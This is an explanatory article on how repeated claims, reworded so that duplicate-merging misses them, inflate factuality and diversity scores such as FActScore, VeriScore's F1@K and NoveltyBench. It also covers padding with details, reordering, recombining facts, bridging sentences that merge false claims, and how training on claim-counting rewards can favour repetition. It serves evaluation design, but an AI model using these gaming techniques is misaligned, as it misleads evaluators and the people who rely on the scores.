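# How reworded repetition inflates scores that count distinct claims, outputs or attacks

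## What is counted, and how repeated content is merged

In many evaluations of language models, a program divides a model's text into units, such as supported facts, distinct answers, citations or attack prompts, and reports how many there are or what share passes a check. Two units that mean the same thing should count once, and merging is the step that groups them. But the party being evaluated (a model, an agent, or the developer of either) also writes the text, and so chooses the wording that merging depends on. If it repeats itself in words that the merging step fails to match, its score rises even though it has added no new content.

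A four-sentence biography might read: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. Warsaw was her birthplace. She came into the world in Warsaw. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911." The last sentence is false, since her 1911 prize was for chemistry and she shared the physics prize in 1903. If every sentence counts as a unit, three of the four are true and the score is 75%, but if the birthplace counts only once, one of two units is true and the score is 50%. The second and third sentences are copies, meaning that they repeat the content of an earlier unit in other words.

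### Decompose, then verify

The best-known counts of this kind come from research on factuality in long answers. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established the method in *FActScore*. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of people and split each biography into "atomic facts" (also called claims or subclaims), short statements that each contain one piece of information. They then checked every statement against Wikipedia and reported the supported share: 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. Human annotators did this work first. In an automated version, one language model splits the text and another judges each statement true or false using passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

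SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extends FActScore's procedure beyond biographies and replaces Wikipedia with Google Search. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) report in *VERISCORE* that SAFE reuses FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged and adds two steps, rewriting each claim to make vague references explicit and discarding claims irrelevant to the question. Their own metric, VeriScore, drops both steps. A model processes the response one sentence at a time, with a few neighbouring sentences as context, and extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence, leaving out advice, opinion and fiction. Each claim then becomes a search query, and a second model uses the results to label the claim supported or unsupported.

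The FActScore and VeriScore papers describe no step that compares one claim with another. FActScore averages over a list of facts, giving each entry equal weight. Its stated assumption that pieces of information do not overlap applies to the knowledge source, not the response. Its annotators could mark a fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant, but had no label for a repetition. VeriScore's notation treats the claims as a set, which strictly would drop an exact repeat but not a reworded one. The steps that Song and colleagues describe for SAFE (extraction, revision, relevance check) also include no comparison between claims, but their account is second-hand, and SAFE's code may do more than it mentions.

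In practice, VeriScore counts some repeated claims as supported. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which reruns published methods for making models more accurate, prints examples. A few newer metrics merge repeated claims. *TriQua* (2026) counts a repeated fact unit once, and on 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore data this brought the number of units in the denominator closer to the number human annotators had found. *Core* (2024) filters out repeated and uninformative claims before scoring.

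### Precision, recall and F1@K

Let T be the number of claims that the extractor finds in a response and S the number that the evidence supports. Factual precision is

P = S / T.

On its own, P rewards saying little. A model that gives two safe facts and stops gets full marks, a weakness that Min and colleagues acknowledge. SAFE and VeriScore therefore add a recall term with a target K, the number of supported claims that earns full recall:

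R_K = min(1, S / K).

The reported score is the harmonic mean of the two,

F1@K = 2 · P · R_K / (P + R_K),

and zero when S is zero. For the Curie biography with K = 4, the merged count gives P = 0.5, R_4 = 0.25 and F1@4 = 0.33. Without merging all three values are 0.75. So the recall term, which exists to stop models from gaining by brevity, makes the payoff from the copies larger here than it was under precision alone.

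K stays fixed while a response is scored, but papers choose it differently. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims extracted from all the models' responses in a domain, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday chatbot requests. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims instead. Either way, K depends on which models are in the pool, and in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* adding one method's responses shifted the median. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), a faster single-model version of the pipeline, defines recall with T in place of S, with the stated aim of preventing gaming. Under that formula, even a false copy adds to recall, although it lowers precision.

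The number of claims can outweigh a small difference in accuracy even when nobody is trying to inflate the score. On FreshQA, a set of questions that mostly need short answers, Claude 3 Haiku got a higher VeriScore than GPT-4o, although a smaller share of its claims were supported (72.7% against 74.7%). K was 4, and Haiku averaged 5.5 claims per response while GPT-4o averaged 3.39.

Another family of metrics counts distinct outputs without checking whether they are true. These metrics merge outputs that mean the same thing and report the number of groups left, called the distinct count. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used this count as a rough measure of how unsure a model is. On the trivia set TriviaQA, they drew ten answers to each question and found an average of 1.89 distinct answers when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. NoveltyBench, a benchmark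 for variety in model output, uses a distinct count as a score to maximise. If merging finds no matches, the distinct count equals the number of outputs.

### Three ways of merging

Kuhn and colleagues also supplied the merging algorithm that much later work borrows. It rests on entailment, the relation in which one statement must be true if another is. Two texts mean the same if each entails the other, which makes the entailment bidirectional. The procedure is greedy, in that it settles each text in turn and never goes back:

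1. The first text opens a group.
2. The next text goes up against the first member of each existing group. A small classifier trained on inference problems labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction, once in each direction. Both texts carry the question in front of them, because the bare word "Paris" entails nothing until one knows what the question was.
3. If both labels are "entailment", the text joins that group. If no group accepts it, it opens a new one.
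4. After the last text, the number of groups is the distinct count.

Merging answers by meaning was originally used to compute semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty over meanings instead of strings. In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Merging the first two reduces the number of distinct answers from three to two and the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33.

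Comparing each text with only one member of each group saves work, but the count can then depend on the order of the texts, because the classifier's verdicts need not be transitive. Suppose it accepts A and B as equivalent, and B and C, but not A and C. In the order A, B, C, the text B joins A's group, then C is compared only with A and starts a second group. In the order B, A, C, all three end up in one group. Kuhn and colleagues mention this possibility and report that it caused no noticeable trouble, but their samples had not been arranged to change the count.

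The classifier's accuracy also depends on the kind of text it receives. It matched the hand labels in 92.7% of 300 cases from one question set and 95.3% of 300 from another. On 100 cases sampled at a high temperature (a setting that makes output more random), where many answers were nonsense, it was right 61% of the time. A party that benefits from the classifier's mistakes has no reason to submit only text it handles well.

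Later papers differ in how they judge entailment. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-3.5 for longer answers. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) keeps a public classifier and merges two answers when the classifier gives entailment a probability above 0.5 in both directions.

Repeated content can also be merged by embedding similarity, without testing whether one text logically entails another. An encoder turns each text into a vector, and the program links every pair of texts whose vectors have a cosine similarity above a chosen threshold. It then needs a rule for chains, since A can be close to B and B to C while A and C are far apart. Some clustering methods merge the whole chain, and others require every member to be close to a central one. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*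 (2025) compared DBSCAN, an algorithm that links neighbours within a set distance, with bidirectional entailment as judged by a small classifier and by a large language model. None of the three methods did best on every measure when compared with one person's grouping of the same answers.

Embeddings are useful because they tolerate differences in wording and order. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives cases in which strict entailment separates equivalent answers, including two correct accounts of what happens to heated ice that present the information in a different order. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distance between their embeddings for a similar reason, so that paraphrases are not counted as separate outcomes. But answers with similar embeddings can still differ in meaning. "Born in 1867" and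 "born in 1876" share nearly all their words and context, and an encoder may well place them close together.

The third method uses a language model as a judge to decide whether two units are equivalent. A program pairs the units, submits each pair to the judge, and groups the units the judge matched. Rajendhran and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge to compare their model's claims with a reference list. Exact string matching counted 23.7% of the claims as correct, while the judge counted 71.6%. They were matching claims between two lists rather than removing repeats within one, and a lenient judge may account for part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that a filter for identical strings would catch few repeats, even when the differences in wording are accidental.

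Judges need many calls because they compare units in pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units. According to Rajendhran and colleagues, an average VeriScore run on a single response involves 23 claims, makes about 60 calls to models or search engines, and takes roughly 100 seconds. Comparing every pair of these claims would take 253 more calls. That increase may be one reason the standard pipelines have no such step.

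### Two errors, and who can cause them

A missed merge counts two copies as separate units, which makes the count too high. A false merge groups units with different content, which makes the count too low. A stricter similarity threshold misses more copies but makes fewer false merges. When the score is the distinct count, the scored party gains only from missed merges. When the score is precision, the scored party gains from missed merges among its true claims and from false merges among its false claims.

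Some overlaps fit neither description neatly. Song and colleagues give an example in which SAFE splits one statement into four claims: Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. The last claim entails the other three, but none of them entails it. A rule that merges claims only when they entail each other would therefore correctly keep all four under its own definition, even though together they tell the reader only about one fact's worth. Song and colleagues warn that such overlaps can have a disproportionate effect on the score.

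The scored party controls much of what determines the count. Its wording determines how a classifier or encoder compares each pair of units, and the order of its content can change the count under a greedy procedure. It also influences how finely its content divides into units. In the instructions that VeriScore gives its extractor, one sentence about the "large, starchy, sweet-tasting tuberous roots" of the sweet potato yields five separate facts, so each extra adjective can become a unit. The scored party also chooses the length, and therefore how many units there are to merge.

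What the party knows about the merging method varies more. It may know nothing and simply paraphrase. It may know the type of method, and reorder information if it expects strict entailment. If the evaluator uses a public classifier with a published threshold, as Pishehvar and colleagues do, anyone can run the same test and keep only the rewordings it fails to match. Or the party may see only its score, but learn from seeing it many times. Rewording that uses such knowledge or feedback is adaptive, and tests a merging method harder than a fixed set of paraphrases does.

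Repetition can inflate scores without bad intent, though deliberate gaming is the plainest case. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tested such gaming by appending phrases with no factual content to summaries to see whether automatic scores would rise. This is padding, which is related to rewording but differs from it because the added phrases make no claims. Optimisation can have the same effect unintentionally. If a developer trains a model on a reward that counts claims, and repetition raises that reward, training will favour repetition. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes a reward of the form S/(T + 1), where S is the number of true claims and T is the total number of claims. With no false claims, one true claim scores 0.5, and the same claim in three unmerged versions scores 0.75.

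Ordinary redundancy also produces repeats. People and models restate a point in the closing sentence, and the extraction step creates other repeats, which are among those TriQua's merging removes. A missed merge adds the same amount to the score whatever produced the repeat, so an inflated score alone is not evidence that anyone cheated.

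## Why unmerged copies raise a score: the formal analysis

Suppose a response contains T claims, S of them supported, and the scored party adds one more claim that has probability q of being supported. Expected precision becomes (S + q) / (T + 1). Subtracting the old precision, P = S / T, gives the change:

(q − P) / (T + 1).

So an extra claim raises expected precision only if its chance of being supported exceeds the current precision. This holds for both new facts and copies. But a model eventually runs out of new facts, and it is probably less sure of the ones it has left. A copy has the same q as its original, so the scored party can pick its safest claim and keep restating it.

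If a response makes ten claims and five are supported, its precision is 50%. Adding thirty reworded versions of one true claim raises precision to 35/40, or 87.5%, if merging misses them all, because the five false claims are now a smaller share of the list. (This and the other worked numbers below are illustrations, not measurements of any system.) With T original claims, F of them false, and n unmerged true copies, precision is 1 − F / (T + n). It approaches 100% as n grows, but each further copy adds less. In this example, reaching 90% takes 40 copies, 95% takes 90, and 99% takes 490.

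If merging catches 80% of the thirty copies, six survive and precision is 11/16, or 68.75%. That is much better than 87.5% but still well above the 50% scored without copies. If the catch rate stayed at 80% for any number of copies, 150 copies would bring the score back to 87.5%. Merging at a fixed rate therefore increases the number of copies needed to inflate the score, but doesn't cap the inflation.

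Copies also carry a risk that separate facts do not, because they are all true or all false together. If the repeated claim is false, thirty unmerged copies lower precision from 50% to 12.5%. Anyone using copies to inflate a score will therefore want to repeat something obviously true, and *Core* lists repeating "the knowledge most likely to be true" as one of the two main ways to inflate factual precision. Its example is a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score. The sentence would also get a perfect score if it appeared once, because repeating a true claim raises precision only when the response also contains errors. In an error-free response, repetition helps only if the metric also rewards length.

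### Length targets and distinct counts

F1@K does reward length. While the number of supported claims is no higher than K, its formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (T + K).

With K = 20, the response with five supported claims out of ten scores 10/30, or 0.33. Adding fifteen unmerged copies of a true claim raises S to 20, T to 25, and the score to 40/45, or 0.89. Precision rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and recall from 0.25 to 1. Another fifteen copies would add only 0.04, because recall is already 1 and only precision can still rise.

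The condition for an extra claim to raise the expected score is also weaker below K. Repeating the subtraction with the simplified formula shows that q only has to exceed half the current F1@K, which is about 0.17 at a score of 0.33. A claim with a one-in-four chance of being right would lower this response's expected precision but raise its expected F1@K. The scored party can therefore raise its expected score by repeating claims it is unsure about, at least until it reaches K.

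Song and colleagues compute K from the whole pool of models, so copies in one model's responses will hardly move it. K would rise if every model added copies. If each added fifteen and K went from 20 to 35, the padded response would score 40/60, or 0.67. The higher K removes some of the gain, but the score is still twice what it would be without any copies.

The arithmetic is simpler for a distinct count, since each missed merge adds one. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts the distinct answers among ten and also computes a second score that takes quality into account. The second score is based on a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability 0.8. The answer in position i gets its quality rating times 0.8 to the power i − 1, or nothing if it is equivalent to an earlier answer. A constant scales the total so that ten distinct answers of equal quality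 score that quality. If a model gives one answer of quality 8 in ten different wordings, it scores 1.79 with perfect merging and 8 with no merging. An unmerged copy adds more the earlier it appears, with 1.43 added in second place and 0.24 in tenth.

Zhang and colleagues normally sample the ten answers independently, so the model has no access to its earlier wordings. They also test a variant in which they keep earlier answers in the conversation and ask the model for a different one. In that variant, the model could reword an earlier answer instead of giving a new one.

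### When false claims merge with each other

Wrong merges can inflate precision, just as missed merges can. If the five false claims in the example are wrongly merged into one, precision rises from 5/10 to 5/6, or 83%. Adding twenty unmerged copies of a true claim would have the same effect.

The scored party can encourage this error by wording its doubtful claims alike, as in "she received a medal in 1931" and "she received a medal in 1934". Sentence encoders tend to match such pairs. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, changed only the key fact in correct answers and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.91 between the contradictory versions. The gain is larger still if the program verifies only one claim per group. A false claim that merges with a true one may then never be checked, and if all five false claims escaped checking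 this way, the response would score 5/5.

Merging false claims raises F1@K less, because it shortens the list without adding supported claims. In the example, the score rises from 0.33 to 0.38.

### Rewording

Hoche and colleagues describe semantic uncertainty methods as an operator that compares two answers, followed by an aggregator that combines all the comparisons into one result. Merging has the same two parts, with a pairwise test, which rewording affects, and a rule that forms groups from the test results.

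Any test for duplicates compares a similarity or probability with a cut-off, and that value shifts with the wording even when the meaning stays the same. The scored party needs a wording that falls on the other side of the cut-off, and it can try as many as it likes. If each paraphrase independently has a 10% chance of being counted as distinct, 22 tries give a 90% chance of at least one success.

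Bidirectional entailment makes it easy to miss a merge, because an error in either direction is enough. A classifier that wrongly rejects 5% of true entailments, independently in each direction, would separate nearly 10% of equivalent pairs. Differences in length alone can cause a missed merge. Hoche and colleagues found that entailment models gave a mean similarity of just 0.29 to pairs of correct answers such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris."

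Training the test on the right kind of pair helps, but it does not remove the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues consider two outputs equivalent if a user who has seen one wouldn't benefit from seeing the other. By this definition, a story retold with the same plot and new character names is a copy. They trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs labelled by that standard. The definition rules out most cosmetic variation, but the classifier only approximates it, and a party looking for copies it fails to merge will look where the approximation is poor.

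### Reordering

Sorting statements into separate groups by sameness makes sense only if sameness is an equivalence relation. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, lists the requirements: every text matches itself, if A matches B then B matches A, and if A matches B and B matches C then A matches C. Kuhn and colleagues cite the last property, transitivity, as their reason for comparing a new answer with only one member of each group. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the same reason for their version of this shortcut.

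On the usual definition, sameness of meaning is transitive, so if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. A classifier's labels for sameness of meaning need not be transitive, and neither need matches based on embeddings. If A and B have cosine similarity τ, and so do B and C, the similarity of A and C can be as low as 2τ² − 1. That is 0.28 at a threshold of 0.8 and 0.62 at 0.9, so A and C can fall well below the threshold even when both match B.

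Whether an entailment model's judgments are transitive has to be tested. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) describes one test, using verbs such as "know" that imply the truth of what follows them. "Ann knew that Henry found John and left" entails "Henry found John and left", which entails "Henry found John", so a model that accepts both steps should also accept that the first sentence entails the last. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, reports that language models lack this kind of consistency. Its example is Macaw, a question-answering model that answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. Macaw is an old model, and the example concerns one-way implication between facts rather than paraphrase, so it shows that the failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often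 it affects merging today.

When matching is not transitive, the number of groups can depend on the order in which items are processed. In the earlier example, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. Greedy merging by first representative gives one group in the two orders that begin with B and two groups in the other four.

The effect grows with the number of copies. Suppose a plain sentence matches nine variants of itself, none of which matches another. If the plain sentence comes first, all ten statements form one group. If it comes anywhere else, there are nine groups, because each variant starts its own and the plain sentence joins the first one it matches. The scored party can therefore get the higher count without searching through orders, as long as it doesn't put the plain sentence first.

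Such a star-shaped arrangement is easy to construct geometrically. If each variant has similarity 0.85 to the plain sentence and the variants differ from it in perpendicular directions, any two variants have similarity 0.85², or about 0.72. At a threshold of 0.8, every variant matches the plain sentence, but no two variants match each other. An embedding space with hundreds of dimensions has room for hundreds of these variants, although fluent sentences with the right meaning may not exist at those points.

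Who controls the order depends on the evaluation. *Core* notes that decomposition usually goes through a text sentence by sentence and concatenates the resulting lists, so the writer of a biography largely decides the order of its claims. With independent samples, the evaluator or chance decides it. Zhang and colleagues also compare each new answer with a random member of each group instead of the first. With A, B and C as above, the orders A, B, C and B, A, C are then both equally likely to give one group or two, so the scored party can no longer determine the count by choosing between these orders. But the order A, C, B still always gives two groups, because A and C have each started a group before B is compared.

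### Padding a fact with details

Rewording and reordering exploit mistakes in the verdicts. Padding can work when every verdict is right, because it changes what the statements say.

Bidirectional merging keeps two claims separate when only one entails the other, as with the Longwood House claims, so adding a single detail to a claim can prevent a merge. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that was asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched and sometimes answered "in 1998" and sometimes "on 1 October 1998". The clustering kept these answers separate, and the method wrongly treated the model as uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues remark that the difference probably did not matter in that context. Someone who wants a longer list could add such details deliberately, writing "Curie was born in 1867", "Curie was born in November 1867" and "Curie was born on 7 November 1867". Correct bidirectional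 merging counts these as three units.

A stricter rule merges two claims if either entails the other. *Core* filters claims on this principle. One of its examples is a chain of four claims about the astronaut Michael Collins, from "was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" down to "was a pilot". The stricter rule keeps one of these claims, while a bidirectional test keeps all four.

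The scored party can evade the stricter rule by adding a different detail each time. "Curie, who had two daughters, was born in Warsaw" and "Curie, who studied at the Sorbonne, was born in Warsaw" both repeat the birthplace, and neither entails the other. This takes more work than paraphrasing, because each detail has to be true, or the whole statement is false, and it cannot already follow from the rest of the sentence. For example, "Curie, who was a person, was born in Warsaw" means the same as "Curie was born in Warsaw".

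If the evaluator splits each sentence before merging, the birthplace separates from the details and its copies can once again be merged. The details remain as separate filler claims, which are true but do not help answer the prompt. Under the formula above, filler claims with q near 1 raise precision even without repetition.

### Splitting and recombining

How a response divides its content also affects its score. Suppose each of the five true claims in the running example is split into two smaller true claims, while the five false ones are combined into a single sentence that counts as one claim. Precision rises from 5/10 to 10/11, or 91%, though the information is the same. An evaluator can avoid this by splitting everything equally finely, but a filter that works on claims after extraction may not restore an even division. *Core* gives an example where the extracted list contains "he has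 excellent communication and interpersonal skills" and each skill separately. The combined claim entails each of the separate ones, so the stricter rule cannot keep it with either. If all claims count equally and the filter keeps as many as it can, it keeps the two smaller claims and drops the combined one.

Recombining facts goes in the other direction and is harder to stop. Six independent true facts, meaning that no collection of them implies any of the others, can be combined three at a time into 20 different sentences. One of these sentences entails another only if it contains all the other's facts, which is impossible because each sentence has a different set of three. A perfect entailment test, applied in both directions and with the stricter rule, would therefore keep all 20, although the reader learns only six facts.

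Under the stricter rule, 20 is also the most statements that six facts can yield by combination, a case of Sperner's theorem from 1928. The six facts can be added one at a time in 720 orders. Along any one order, each longer combination entails the shorter ones before it, so a collection without entailments can contain at most one combination from that order. Each three-fact combination appears in 36 orders (six ways to arrange the facts inside it, times six for those outside), and combinations of any other size appear in more. The collection can therefore hold at most 720/36 = 20 combinations. A rule that merges only equivalent statements limits the count much less, because all 63 non-empty combinations differ in meaning and so all count.

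Under the stricter rule, four facts yield 6 statements, eight yield 70 and ten yield 252. Three facts or fewer yield no more statements than there are facts.

Suppose a response contains six true facts and six false ones, so its precision is 50%. Replacing the true facts with the 20 statements that each combine three of them raises precision to 20/26, or 77%. But each fact appears in ten of the 20 statements, so if one of the six is wrong, half of the statements are wrong. If each fact independently has a 90% chance of being true, a three-fact statement is true only 73% of the time, so recombination helps when the facts are close to certain.

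A decomposer that breaks each statement back into its parts can undo this inflation if it splits every statement to the same level and a merging step then compares claims across the whole response. The 20 statements mention six facts ten times each, so the merging step must recognise all ten versions of each fact to reduce the 60 mentions to six units. Without that step, decomposition makes the inflation worse, because the list now holds 60 true claims and six false ones, and precision is 91%. This happens in systems that decompose sentence by sentence and never compare the results. Even with a merging step, copies remain if the decomposer words the same fact in ways that the step cannot match.

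Some recombinations have no obvious parts to split into. From the dates of six events, a writer can produce 15 true comparisons of the form "the first event happened before the second". A decomposer may well leave each comparison whole because it already reads as one fact. No single comparison entails another, but the five that link each event to the next jointly entail all 15. Pairwise tests miss this because they check only whether one claim entails another, not what several claims imply jointly. The same is true of the three-fact statements, where two that share no fact jointly entail the other 18.

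### Copies have to evade each other

To gain thirty extra units, a scored party has to write thirty copies that the merging test fails to match with the original or with each other. Two copies that match count once. The original and its copies make 31 statements, or 465 pairs, and all 31 count only if the test misses every pair.

A catch rate for pairs therefore means something different from a catch rate for copies. In the opening example, merging caught 80% of the copies. Suppose instead that the test recognises 80% of equivalent pairs, with independent errors, and that merging uses first representatives. The first extra unit appears when the test fails to match a copy to the original, which takes five paraphrases on average. The second appears when the test fails to match a copy to either the original or the first surviving copy, which has probability 0.04 and takes another 25 paraphrases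 on average. The third takes another 125. Thirty copies yield about two extra units, and precision ends near 7/12, or 58%, instead of 68.75%. Six extra units would take nearly 20,000 paraphrases.

Blind paraphrasing therefore takes steeply increasing effort. Adaptive rewriting avoids much of that effort if the scored party can run the same test in private, though the search still takes work. Wordings that are far apart are also likely to be longer and stranger, and some will mean something different and possibly false.

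The calculation assumed independent errors, which favours the evaluator by making inflation look harder than it can be. Padding and recombination separate every pair by the same mechanism, so the twentieth statement is no harder to add than the second until the details or facts run out. A systematic weakness in the test, such as treating sentences of different lengths as distinct, falls between independent errors and these two methods. It separates some pairs, but a sentence about a birthplace can have only so many lengths.

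### Comparing with one representative or linking everything

An evaluator can also make evasion harder by changing the rule that builds the groups. Instead of comparing each statement with a representative, it can compare all pairs and merge everything that is linked, directly or through other statements. For the case in which A matches B, B matches C, and A does not match C, the rules give these numbers of groups:

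| Rule | Order A, B, C | Order B, A, C | Order A, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the first member of each group | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Compare with a random member of each group | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Join the first group in which any member matches | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Merge everything linked | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last rule gives the same result whatever order the claims are processed in. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which measures how varied the claims in model outputs are, assigns a claim to a group if the claim and at least one member of the group entail each other. If that is all the procedure does, its result still depends on order, because a claim that matches two existing groups joins only one of them and the two groups stay separate.

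Full linking works well against random misses. If the test recognises only one in five equivalent pairs among the 31 statements, comparison with first representatives leaves nine or ten groups. Full linking puts all 31 in one group about 96% of the time, because a statement stays separate only if the test misses its match with all the others. Full linking does nothing against a party that has checked in advance that the test misses every pair, because no grouping rule can supply links that the pairwise test doesn't find.

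The drawback is that distinct items can be linked through a chain of similar ones. "The treaty ended the war" is close to "the treaty largely ended the war", which is close to "the treaty largely ended the fighting", and a few more steps reach "the treaty briefly reduced the fighting". Random errors have the same effect on a larger scale. Liu models a judge's verdicts as random links in a network, with one probability of a link for pairs that mean the same and another for pairs that don't. If the probability for pairs with different meanings is 1%, then 23 distinct claims, a typical number for one response, form 253 pairs and should produce two or three false links, which do limited damage. With 200 distinct claims, each has about two false links, and by a standard result on random networks roughly four fifths of the claims end up in one group.

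*What and Whose Knowledge?* splits oversized groups afterwards with DBSCAN, and it saves comparisons by testing each claim only against its nearest neighbours in an embedding space. Both steps are sensible for ordinary text, but many copies of one claim also form a large group, and the second pass may separate them again. Liu proposes spectral clustering, which uses the overall pattern of links and so is less affected by a few stray ones, and proves that the resulting entropy estimate converges on the true value as the number of texts grows. The method needs the number of groups as an input, which is what a distinct count is meant to measure, though Liu describes ways to estimate it. The proof also assumes that the chance of a link depends on whether two texts share a meaning and not on how someone chose to word them.

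Chaining can help the party being scored. In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013) studied single linkage, which measures the distance between two clusters by their closest members. They showed that an attacker can join two clusters by placing a point between them. In their experiments, the algorithm chose the number of clusters again after each added point, and the main result was that the original clusters fragmented. With a fixed similarity threshold, however, an added point can join existing groups but never split one. A party scored on precision could therefore add bridging sentences to merge its own false claims. If it makes five true claims and five false ones, it needs at most four such sentences to merge the false claims into one group, which raises its score from 5/10 to 5/6 if the bridges link to nothing else.

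## Tests of merging on sentence pairs

Every grouping rule relies on judgments about whether two units match, so how much reworded copies raise a score depends on how often those judgments are wrong. Researchers have measured such errors for years in work on paraphrase detection, where a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. These tests cover one component of the attack and don't measure the inflated score itself. The best-known result mostly concerns false merges rather than missed ones.

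### Sentences that share their words

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) presents 108,463 pairs of sentences that use nearly the same words, only some of which are paraphrases. In the paper's example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights to Florida from NYC" mean the same thing, but "flights from Florida to New York" describes the opposite trip, even though it has exactly the same words as the first phrase. A model that relies on shared words will merge all three, and including the third is a false merge.

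Earlier training data gave models little chance to learn that sentences with the same words can differ in meaning. A standard set of 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora contains only about a thousand pairs with identical words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He used two methods to make harder pairs. In the first, a program swapped words of the same type within a sentence, and a language model picked the most natural result. This usually changed the meaning, and human judges decided that 67% of the pairs made from Quora questions and 88% of those made from Wikipedia sentences were not paraphrases. The second method translated sentences into German and back, which often changed the word order but kept the meaning in 95% of cases. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

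Six models trained on the Quora data scored 83% to 91% on ordinary Quora pairs, but only 29% to 39% on the Quora part of PAWS. BERT, the strongest, fell from 90.5% to 33.5%. About 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so labelling every pair a paraphrase would score about 31%. BERT did barely better, which suggests that nearly all its errors were false merges. Adding some 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised its accuracy on the PAWS pairs to 85% without lowering its accuracy on ordinary pairs.

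The improvement carried over only partly to other text. A second model, DIIN, scored 92.9 on the Wikipedia pairs after training on Wikipedia examples, but 70.5 after training on Quora examples. The score combines precision and recall over all thresholds. An evaluator who trains a merging classifier on one kind of text should expect a similar loss on another.

The back-translated pairs test missed merges more directly. In one, "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" becomes "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia". The published accuracies pool these pairs with the swapped ones, so the rate of missed merges can't be separated out. But a model that merges almost anything with shared words should match most of them. Zhang, Baldridge and He give BERT's result for only one such pair, in which a birth year and a birth country change places. BERT matched the two sentences even without PAWS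 training. A writer who wants copies to survive merging probably has to change the words as well as their order, at least against detectors of this type.

### Paraphrases that look different

Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, paid people to do almost exactly that. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a sentence and had to write another with the same meaning that looked as different as possible. An entailment model checked whether each sentence entailed the other. A second model, BLEURT, scored how alike the two were, usually on a range from −2.2 to 1.1. The payment in dollars was

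reward = m / (1 + e^(5b))²,

where b is the BLEURT score and m is 1 if the entailment model accepted both directions and 0 if it did not. An accepted paraphrase with a BLEURT score of 0.5 earned less than a cent, one with a score of 0 earned 25 cents, and one with a score of −0.5 earned about 85 cents. Workers could check the payment and revise before submitting, so this was adaptive rewriting, with feedback from a similarity measure.

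Workers made 5,007 attempts to reword 1,631 sentences. An attempt passed if the entailment model accepted it and BLEURT scored it 0.5 or lower. About 53% of attempts passed, and workers found a passing version for 75% of the sentences. Nighojkar and Licato then ran a paraphrase detector trained on pairs of tweets on all the attempts, including the failures. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The detector got 0.36 on an older set of news sentences and 0.22 on the workers' pairs. On F1, it did worse than a program that calls every pair a paraphrase.

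Training on pairs of this kind helped. Nighojkar and Licato added 3,746 of the workers' pairs to the training data, then about 138,000 more written by a language model that they had trained on the same reward. They published only the two summary scores, but these and the share of paraphrases in the test set are enough to work out both error rates:

| Training data | MCC | Paraphrases missed | Non-paraphrases accepted |
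|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets only | 0.218 | 21% | 59% |
| Tweets and workers' pairs | 0.440 | 15% | 42% |
| Tweets, workers' pairs and machine-written pairs | 0.525 | 21% | 26% |

So the near-chance result came mainly from false merges here as well. The original detector recognised about four in five paraphrases but also accepted more than half of the pairs that differed in meaning. Training on the workers' pairs reduced both errors. Training on the machine-written pairs gave the best MCC but returned the rate of missed paraphrases to its original level. Missed paraphrases inflate counts, so an evaluator worried about inflation would do better with the second detector than the third.

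The labels are a problem because they came from the entailment model, not from people. The model labelled "Break a leg!" and "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent. It also did not match a sentence about a magistrate in Fort Lauderdale with a faithful rewording, because the new version mentioned that the city is in Florida. Any rewording the model failed to match was labelled a non-paraphrase, so the task cannot measure how often the model misses copies. An evaluator who merged with the same model would catch every labelled paraphrase by construction. The experiment does show that a detector trained on ordinary paraphrases misses about a fifth of the rewordings that an entailment model matches.

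For the machine-written pairs, the language model had up to fifty tries at each news sentence. Only 6% of its attempts passed, but it found a passing version for 56% of the sentences, so a low success rate per attempt gives little protection when attempts take little effort.

### Rephrased benchmark questions

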